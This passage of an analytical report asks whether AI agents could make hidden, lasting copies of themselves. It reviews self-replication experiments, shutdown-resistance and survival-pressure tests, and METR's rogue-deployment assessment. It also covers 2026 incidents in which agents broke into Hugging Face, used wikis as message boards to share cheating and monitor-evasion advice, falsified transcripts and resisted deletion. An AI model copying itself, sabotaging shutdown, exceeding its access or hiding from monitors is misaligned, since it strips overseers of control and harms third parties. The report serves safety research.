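According to Nolan, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's own test software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Kurtzer concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers had removed some security measures. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small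 AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes the technology site Ars Technica, which called the finding "necessarily tempered".

The missing password is a fair objection to the success rate, and Zhou and Freeman accept it. They describe the results as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). But Kimwolf got into two million devices without AI, so access to this sort of hardware is not much of a barrier in practice. Another objection is that the researchers told the agents to spread. This matters for accidents but hardly at all for crime, because a criminal would give the same instruction.

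Saxton, who writes about AI security, tried a small experiment on the cheap single-board computer that helps run his house. He installed a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than he could read. But it passed only six of eight simple checks, and in one of them it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list of devices it was allowed to use. The 4-billion-parameter version, which he expected to do better, would not fit alongside the board's normal work. He tested only one board for one evening, but the trade-off is general. A model small enough to run quickly on a single cheap device makes elementary mistakes, while a more capable one has to run very slowly across many devices.

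Zhou and Freeman expect the trade-off to ease. They forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and that small self-copying models may be possible soon after. As of early December 2026, that deadline was still a few weeks away. Even if the forecast proves correct, matching GLM-5.2 on a simplified, unsecured network would not show that a small model could spread as a worm across home computers.

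Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion-parameter limit, had already copied its own weights through a chain of servers in May. Those servers were harder to break into than a TV box, but installation was much easier because they had data-centre GPUs and familiar software. The forecast is therefore mainly about whether small models can cope with awkward hardware. Copies that could run only on servers would have far fewer machines to run on.

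The researchers estimate that the number of copies of a worm like this would take days to double, which gives defenders more time than the Palisade agents would. The worm would also be fairly conspicuous, because even a compressed model takes up several gigabytes, and an internet provider could notice a TV box that suddenly sends that much data. Defenders can make the number of copies shrink without protecting every device, and the researchers point to Britain's ban on weak default passwords as the sort of measure that helps. However, such measures would not find the last few infected boxes.

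### Replication in companies' safety frameworks

While these results were improving, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving replication less weight in deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, no longer has a threshold for replication, according to Air and colleagues.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as version 3.0. The model later installed working copies in 81% of the Palisade runs, against 6% for a model nine months older. This doesn't show that the old threshold would have held back the release, since the targets were easy and the model was installing weights that anyone can download. But a company that drops a threshold just as its models approach it gives up a fixed point at which it would have had to show that its safeguards were good enough.

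There is a reasonable case for the change. The ability to replicate now comes largely from general skill with software, so every capable model would eventually cross a replication threshold, including models whose weights are well protected. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, it may be more useful to test whether an agent could access the weights or start unauthorised copies inside the company. This argument holds only if the company runs those tests instead, and as strictly.

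The UK institute still treats replication as a precursor to AI systems evading human control. A major Chinese assessment of frontier risks lists it as one of five critical areas, alongside cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research.

A company's framework also covers only its own models. All the models that copied their own weights in the Palisade tests were open-weight models from Alibaba, and the models that Zhou and Freeman split up, installed or used to direct the worm came from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai. Even if Anthropic had kept its original threshold and enforced it strictly, the threshold would not have applied to any of them.

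## Laboratory tests of whether models resist removal without being told to

The agents in those tests copied themselves because researchers told them to. An unintended copy would have to come from a model that copies itself, or resists removal, while doing some other task. Several teams have set up situations where this might happen and counted how often it did.

### Copying under pressure

The most direct tests come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents ordinary jobs on a cluster that uses Kubernetes, common software for running programs across many machines. Companies often use Kubernetes to handle extra traffic by running more copies of a program. In these tests, the program was the agent itself, which had permission to change the number of copies but no instructions that mentioned copying. Each copy included the weights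 if the model was open-weight, but only the agent software and its settings if the model was Claude, GPT or Gemini.

The team tested 21 configurations, counting a model with and without its reasoning mode as two, and ran each ten times in each of two scenarios. In the first, requests piled up and the agent had to bring its response times back to normal. Three copies were enough to do this, so any trial with more than three counted as "overuse".

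In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the agent to free up resources, while the agent's instructions made continuous service its "primary mission". Adding copies to the same group helped only briefly, because the process kept shrinking that group. The lasting solution was to set up a separate group, which the researchers call an escape. They counted it as overuse when an agent made more copies or groups than it needed.

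| Model (ten trials per scenario) | Overuse under heavy load | Overuse under threat of termination | Escapes under threat of termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 10 | 7 | 1 |
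| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 21 configurations | 71 of 210 | 67 of 210 | 25 of 210 |

The threat of termination changed which models showed overuse but did not raise the overall rate. Overuse by Qwen2.5-72B fell from ten trials to none, while overuse by Claude Sonnet 4 rose from none to nine. Zhang and colleagues conclude that survival pressure may override a model's safety training.

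The agents' assigned job explains these results at least as well as self-preservation does. They had orders to keep the service running, and creating a new group of copies was the only lasting way to do that. A model that understood this would create one group, and an overcautious model would create several. Some of the zeros reflect incompetence rather than restraint, since Qwen2.5-72B usually added copies to the group that the process was shutting down. Qwen3-8B sometimes mistook the first service in an alphabetical list for its own and copied that instead, which did not help it survive.

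A smaller experiment separated copying to do the job from copying in response to the threat. The team repeated the heavy-load scenario with four model configurations and told them not to use any of the cluster's resources. Overuse by o4-mini fell from six trials to none, while overuse by Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell only from ten to seven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials, though never too many, so it apparently broke the rule to do the job.

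The researchers then added a warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. Overuse by o4-mini rose from zero of ten trials to two of ten, and no other model's rate rose. If the warning had no effect, both of those trials would still fall in the warned group about a quarter of the time. A strong drive to survive should have produced a larger increase.

Ordinary Kubernetes tools would list these copies, so they were not hidden. The models are also old. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for other dangers, but its replication results cover the same 21 older configurations.

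### Agents competing for a machine

Hidden copies would often have to share machines with other software, including other copies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents had incompatible jobs on one server. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. All three ran on the same model, and the researchers did not tell them about one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each Claude model it tested.

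All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out and, by Anthropic's account, used self-replicating malware. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting out the rest or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had won by force and then backed down. Agents that made a truce often removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

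Identical weights don't guarantee cooperation, so hidden copies with conflicting instructions might interfere with one another. But defenders can't rely on this, because copies with the same instructions would have less to disagree about, and the agents running on Mythos 5 nearly always reached an agreement.

These agents fought over which programming language a piece of software should use, and nobody had threatened them with shutdown. Determination to finish a task can therefore lead to serious sabotage even when the agent faces no threat. It can also damage a resource that all the agents need. In another Anthropic experiment, agents flooded a shared job queue with limited capacity, and one run produced 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs.

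### The 2025 shutdown tests

Palisade Research ran the best-known shutdown tests in May 2025. A model worked through simple maths problems, and after the third it received a warning that asking for the next one would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, compared with 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*.

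Resistance was much rarer when the instructions asked the model to allow the shutdown. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that o3 resisted in 7 of 100 runs and codex-mini, another OpenAI model, in 12. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied every time.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that the models' instructions conflicted and did not make clear which mattered more. Its researchers built a similar but stricter test, which counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs with the original instructions and in 84% when told in advance to allow a shutdown. Once the instructions stated that shutdown took priority over the task, it complied in all 1,000 runs.

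It also complied in all 1,000 runs when the researchers added that shutdown meant deletion and replacement by a newer model. The clearer instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini. Under the original instructions, all three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

Palisade's follow-up included GPT-5 and Grok 4. Clearer instructions reduced resistance but often did not end it, even when they ranked shutdown above everything else, as Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own test and found it less effective than DeepMind's wording. A few words can determine whether models resist frequently or not at all, and a developer can't be sure of having found the right words for every situation.

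### Survival or an unfinished job

Palisade and Google DeepMind largely agree that the models resisted shutdown in order to finish the task, but it isn't clear how reassuring this is. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. The commenter argued that a model that works this out during a maths test could do so elsewhere, and that an explicit instruction overrides the reasoning in one case without removing it. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish a particular task differs from a general tendency to stay running, and that the test is evidence only of the former.

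A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task should accept shutdown once the task is done, while one with a drive to survive would keep resisting. But an agent told to keep a service available or to keep earning money has a task that never ends, so excessive persistence at the task could produce a lasting copy even if the agent has no desire to survive.

The best test for telling the two apart is *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave ten models from 2026 seven workplace computing tasks under eight sets of conditions, for 1,680 runs in all. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut, which the rules prohibited in most versions. In one, the agent had to finish an analysis before a machine was due to be decommissioned, and could cheat by tampering with the shutdown controls.

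Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in about 17% of their runs. Blocking the approved route raised the rate from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210, but describing the stakes as critical or existential did not raise it. When the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task cut its use from about 8% to under 1%. A review of the transcripts confirmed that the agent took a shortcut to complete its task in 83 cases, and in 74 of them it had tried the approved route first.

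This pattern is what we would expect from over-persistence, and it suggests a defence that is easy to add. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with a blocked route. This fell to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report being stuck, and a reminder of the policy worked equally well.

One of the shortcuts resembled making a small stored copy. Agents handling support tickets could leave hidden notes for their own later sessions, although they had an approved way to hand over work. This task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases, in 960 runs.

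Over-persistence is a weaker explanation for the results of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. All eight models in the study, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model, compromising their assigned task. The behaviour included making deliberate errors, disabling shutdown processes and copying weights out. The researchers had told the models only about past dealings with the other model, and Song told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting it.

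Saving another model does nothing to complete the assigned task, so the models must have had some other reason, though not necessarily a drive to survive. Fortune (2026) later reported the researchers' suggestions that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A model that reads about a helpful colleague facing deletion may also continue the story as fiction usually does. It is harder to dismiss the finding that the models protected themselves more strongly when another model was present.

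The 99% rate is the highest in the study, not an average. Even so, defenders who use one model to look for hidden copies of another shouldn't assume that it will report them.

Over-persistence remains the better explanation for the results of most single-agent tests, because threats to the agent's own existence made little difference in the Shanghai study and none in Google DeepMind's test. These results don't rule out a weak preference for survival, especially one that clear instructions can override.

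### From staged scenarios to deployed systems

A staged scenario can show that a behaviour is possible and which conditions make it more common, but it is much weaker evidence of how often deployed systems behave that way. A model may resist shutdown more than it would at work if it treats the scenario as a puzzle, or behave better than usual if it treats it as a safety test. In Google DeepMind's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply at once. With advance warning, it failed to comply at once in fewer runs, but it raised this possibility in 89% of them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 transcripts in which a model clearly recognised a possible test, but a model may treat a scenario as a test without mentioning it.

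A low rate in a small test can also correspond to many cases in practice. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%. If a company's agents faced similar dilemmas 10,000 times a day, they could take up to about 180 shortcuts a day at that rate, though probably few would involve copying anything.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could make AI systems hard to control. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication "speculative". These labels describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and they covered only systems available by mid-2025.

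The reviewers add that it may not be possible to test the most dangerous behaviours both realistically and responsibly. To find out whether an agent would hide a lasting copy of itself on a real network, researchers would have to give it a real chance to succeed.

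## What has been found inside AI companies and in deployed agents

AI companies already give agents something close to a real chance to make hidden, lasting copies of AI systems, because staff let agents work on internal systems with much of an employee's access. In 2026, outsiders got their first detailed look at what those agents do, through an organised assessment and a series of unplanned incidents.

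### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about what its agents could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR then asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Means are the harmful things an agent can do, motive is whether it might try, and opportunity is whether it could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

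The agents lacked the means to make a deployment highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits apply when the company is already looking, which leaves open how long it would take to start.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they did much worse at stealth and at predicting what an opponent would do. METR's tester drew up 16 strategies against Anthropic's monitoring that would work and 16 that wouldn't, and Anthropic's best models scored close to chance at telling them apart. The agents were also weak at making money, which a copy would need to do if it had to rent its own GPUs. According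 to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing across four runs.

Most of the evidence about why agents misbehave comes from cases of cheating. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish a hard task, or to look as if they had. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, found that the account had run out of credit, and looked online for a free model from another provider. This is a minor example of an agent seeking computing power on its own initiative, and it did so to finish a job. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. That is consistent with the staged tests, where unfinished tasks explained most of the resistance to shutdown.

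To study what opportunities a hostile model would have, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as one. He could disable or mislead the company's monitors with modest effort. He still estimated that Anthropic would catch a rogue agent within a few days, or weeks at most, because achieving anything serious takes many separate actions. If each action independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert would be 63% after 100 actions and over 99% after 500.

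METR adds that monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. The models METR studied had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a company could read the equivalent of those notes. This advantage may be shrinking. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI, in its own evaluations of Astra, a model it released later in the year, found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour.

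Rein's estimate is one expert's judgement about one company, and it concerns an agent that keeps working. An agent that made a stored copy and then stopped would take far fewer actions, so the estimate would be much less favourable to the defender.

METR is unusually open about the limits of the exercise. Its agreements didn't let companies veto the public report, but a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its findings. These limits probably affect what outsiders can learn about individual companies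 more than they affect the overall conclusion.

That conclusion may now be out of date, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but the reviews it published that autumn were narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty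 and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Rein's "days or weeks" could soon be compared with a real case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied them with software. Many of these agents were meant to work in isolation, without internet access. Over the next few weeks, the agents used the service as a message board, reached the internet and gained administrator rights over the service.

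OpenAI had two early chances to understand what was going on. In late May, an internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the later trouble did not know how significant this was. The second chance came on 4 July, when the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. Agents in a new round of tests set up another board on 8 July, the day the rebuild was finished according to the timeline.

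They broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and spread through several of its systems over the weekend. From 13 to 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, 68 days after the first note.

Hugging Face, the victim, was quicker to disclose the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the discovery to earlier that week. Software that uses a language model to sort security signals had flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It had to use an open-weight model because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data.

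Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. On 20 July, OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, then examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Most had started with tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.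 The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so this too looks like extreme persistence at a task.

OpenAI's account mentions no copied weights, and the agents depended on OpenAI's servers for inference. Hugging Face removed the agents' foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

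The agents' shared work outlasted individual agents. When one run ended, agents in later runs could read the board and carry on, and the agent that started the board had a designated successor that organised hundreds of others. A group of agents can therefore persist without making any copies, as long as the company keeps launching new agents that can find the old notes. Stopping the runs doesn't end the group's work if the notes and the stolen access remain, and the events of 8 July showed that new agents with the same reasons can start again even after the notes are wiped.

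OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That result may somewhat overstate how well monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident. Still, the simplest explanation for the 68 days is that OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's production harness and instructions, so the rate in internal tests is a poor guide to the rate among customers.

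The outside investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier training incidents and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the investigators had six days on site. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and they had so much to read that they had to delegate much of it to AI agents that were often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, though every instance that METR saw was small. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who thought it hard to rule out more extensive falsification because it might also be harder to detect.

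### The message board on a German wiki

Other OpenAI agents had meanwhile been using DseWiki for much the same purpose. The site is a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, swapping answers to test questions as well as advice on cheating and avoiding human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

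According to Willison's timeline, agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up what looked like spam. Two weeks later, traffic rose to about 13,000 edits in a week. When the agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages, they made backup copies and told one another where to find them. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on another topic on 1 and 2 July.

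The agents stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had looked at the wiki, according to the Nightingale collective, the independent researchers who investigated the incident. They inferred that OpenAI had found the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI took up to four weeks to stop them and then did not tell the public. The researchers did not find the edits until late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters published the story in early September, but did not say when it had learned of it.

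Nobody has described a copy of a model on the wiki. The agents left text, which takes no computing power to maintain and could be read by any later agent with internet access. The backup pages are the closest thing in these incidents to deliberate resistance to removal, but they protected the agents' notes and did not keep the agents running.

Volunteers found traces of agents on further sites within days of the Reuters report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the number at 12, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July. The edits were public, but so few over a couple of months are easy to overlook on a small website.

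### A health portal and a government laboratory

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay of around three months is a problem even if an agent leaves nothing behind, because the system's owners have no reason to check for leftovers until they learn of the breach.

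The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was much faster with an incident of its own. It was running a hacking exercise with seven models, with internet access deliberately enabled and some safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

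The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Detecting the activity within three days is a good result, although AISI points out that the alert came from general security monitoring and that it had no live monitoring of the exercise itself.

Stopping the runs did not remove everything. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files for others to reuse. Later agents found and used them, which connected separate runs, as had happened at OpenAI. AISI worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to remove what was left.

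### Anthropic's transcript search

Anthropic searched its own records for incidents of this kind, and the search is the best public evidence of how hard it is to rule out others. The company began with roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In these, it found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July.

Anthropic had used AI agents for the search so that it could disclose the first three incidents quickly, but the agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. They showed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

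Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. They included training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

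All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In this case an agent put software on other people's machines, though the software was not a copy of the model. Anthropic found no sign that the agents had worked together or tried to hide what they did, and it has notified the affected parties.

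The models in the missed set reached the internet because nobody had realised that the connection was open. A company that doesn't know about a connection may also leave the affected runs off its list of runs to check, so its search would miss them. Searching nearly all runs is a sensible way to avoid this, but it requires a crude first filter, and in this case nobody looked more closely at the 98% of transcripts that the filter didn't select.

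The wider search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging but not a strong test of it. A method with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what these incidents looked like, and a different kind might be harder to recognise. When the company tested its monitors on the three earlier incidents, one type of monitor that reviews reasoning after the event missed the worst of them, the Mythos 5 case.

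A more basic limit for detecting hidden copies is that these transcripts only record what a model did in sessions that Anthropic ran. They might show an agent making a copy, but a copy running on somebody else's hardware would not appear in Anthropic's logs. Even 481 million clean transcripts would therefore provide no direct evidence about copies made from stolen weights or open-weight models.

METR is to investigate the four incidents independently, on better terms than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident periods and confidential conversations with staff.

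### How long discovery took

The incidents differ in how long people took to notice anything and how long they took to work out what it was.

| Incident | Start | First sign noticed | Unauthorised AI activity understood or disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board inside OpenAI | 12 May | About 2 weeks, by an internal team | 68 days, after a security alert |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | A few days, by Hugging Face | 9 days, when OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
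| German wiki | 24 May | 9 days, by a moderator | Up to 4 weeks by OpenAI (inferred); about 3 months by outside researchers |
| Medicare portal | June | Unclear | About 3 months until the government knew |
| AISI's hacking exercise | 25 July | 3 days, by the security team | Same day |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | About 7 months, by staff preparing files for METR | Same month |

Where the date of the first sign is known, someone usually noticed something within two weeks of it, in line with Rein's estimate. Recognizing that AI agents were responsible took longer. A moderator saw spam and a security team saw a crashed service, but neither had the information to connect it with a group of AI agents. Routinely asking whether an agent could have caused an odd event would help more with this than better alarms.

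These incidents were also easy to notice. The agents crashed a service, made thousands of edits in a week and attacked a company that had its own security team. The incidents are a poor sample for estimating how long a quiet copy would last, because it would give people less to notice.

### Whether any copy has lasted outside a test

None of these incidents involved a confirmed lasting, self-sustaining AI copy outside a test. In each case, the agents either ran on the computers of the organisation that had launched them or used models that a company was serving, and they stopped when that organisation stopped them or the runs ended. Elsewhere, they left text, accounts, stolen credentials and malicious software.

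There are decent reasons to think this reflects reality and not just poor detection. A frontier model needs expensive hardware, and the agents METR studied in early 2026 were bad at stealth. The agents in the incidents were trying to pass tests, and a permanent copy is of little use for that. METR (2026) also made an initial scan of its own evaluations and, by the end of August, had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

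But the lack of reports adds little to these reasons. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden copy exists somewhere. If such a copy would have had a 90% chance of being found and reported by now, the lack of reports should lower their estimate to about 1%. If that chance were only 30%, their estimate should fall only to about 7%. The wiki went unreported for about three months although anyone could read it, and Anthropic found its fourth incident by accident, so 30% seems closer to the truth for a quiet copy.

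Companies may also know of incidents they have not made public. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most serious, but those reports go to regulators. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki incident but would not say when. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that outside investigators depend on the companies for access, so they have to consider how hard they can press them.

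Agents may not stay bad at stealth for much longer either. Moody quotes Cotra's forecast, made shortly after the Hugging Face investigation, that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. She thought another jump in the scale and ambition of their misbehaviour, like the one she had just seen, could motivate them to try.

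## How long hidden implants have gone unfound in ordinary networks

Nobody has documented a hidden, lasting copy of an AI system, but security companies have decades of case reports on implants, malicious software that intruders leave in a system to keep their access. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time, or how long an intruder is in a system before being detected, was 14 days across its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before.

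Victims found the first evidence in 52% of cases, up from 43%. An outsider, such as the police or a security company, told them in 34%. In the other 14%, the attackers announced themselves, as ransomware gangs do when they want to be paid. The median time to discovery was nine days when the victim made the discovery and 25 days when an outsider did, according to a press report reposted on longform.social. Outsiders find the cases that the victim's own staff missed, so their longer median doesn't mean that they are slow.

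### Why the median hides the longest stays

The median dwell time is the middle value, so it would still be 14 days if the longest tenth of intrusions lasted ten years instead of one. It also combines intruders with different goals. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand money, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. The overall median therefore partly measures how long criminals wait before making their demands.

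Spies have no reason to reveal themselves, and the median espionage intrusion went undetected for 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who also aim to keep their access for a long time. An AI copy that benefits from staying unnoticed is more like these intruders than a ransomware gang, so 122 days is a better starting estimate for it than 14.

The overall median can also change without defenders getting better or worse. Mandiant attributes the rise to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it observed in 2025, double their share in 2024.

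Even a correct median duration can mislead someone who wants to know what is in a network today. Suppose intrusions begin at a steady rate, and out of every 100, 90 last 14 days and 10 last 393 days. The median is 14 days and the average is about 52. But on any given day, about three quarters of the intrusions under way are the long ones, because each lasts 28 times as long. If the long ones lasted five years, they would make up about 94% of the intrusions under way, and the median would still be 14 days.

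### Five cases and how they came to light

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor (an implant that lets intruders back into a system) that suspected Chinese spies used against American law firms and technology companies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. This average isn't directly comparable with Mandiant's medians, since a few very long stays can pull it up. It could also be too low. In many cases the victim's logs did not go back far enough to show how the intruders got in, so some stays may have begun before the earliest surviving evidence.

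Multiple Mandiant customers found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups for patterns that investigators had seen in other samples. In several cases the implant was no longer on the live system, and only a backup showed that it had been there. These searches depended on someone having already found a sample elsewhere. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years, until autumn 2027 or later.

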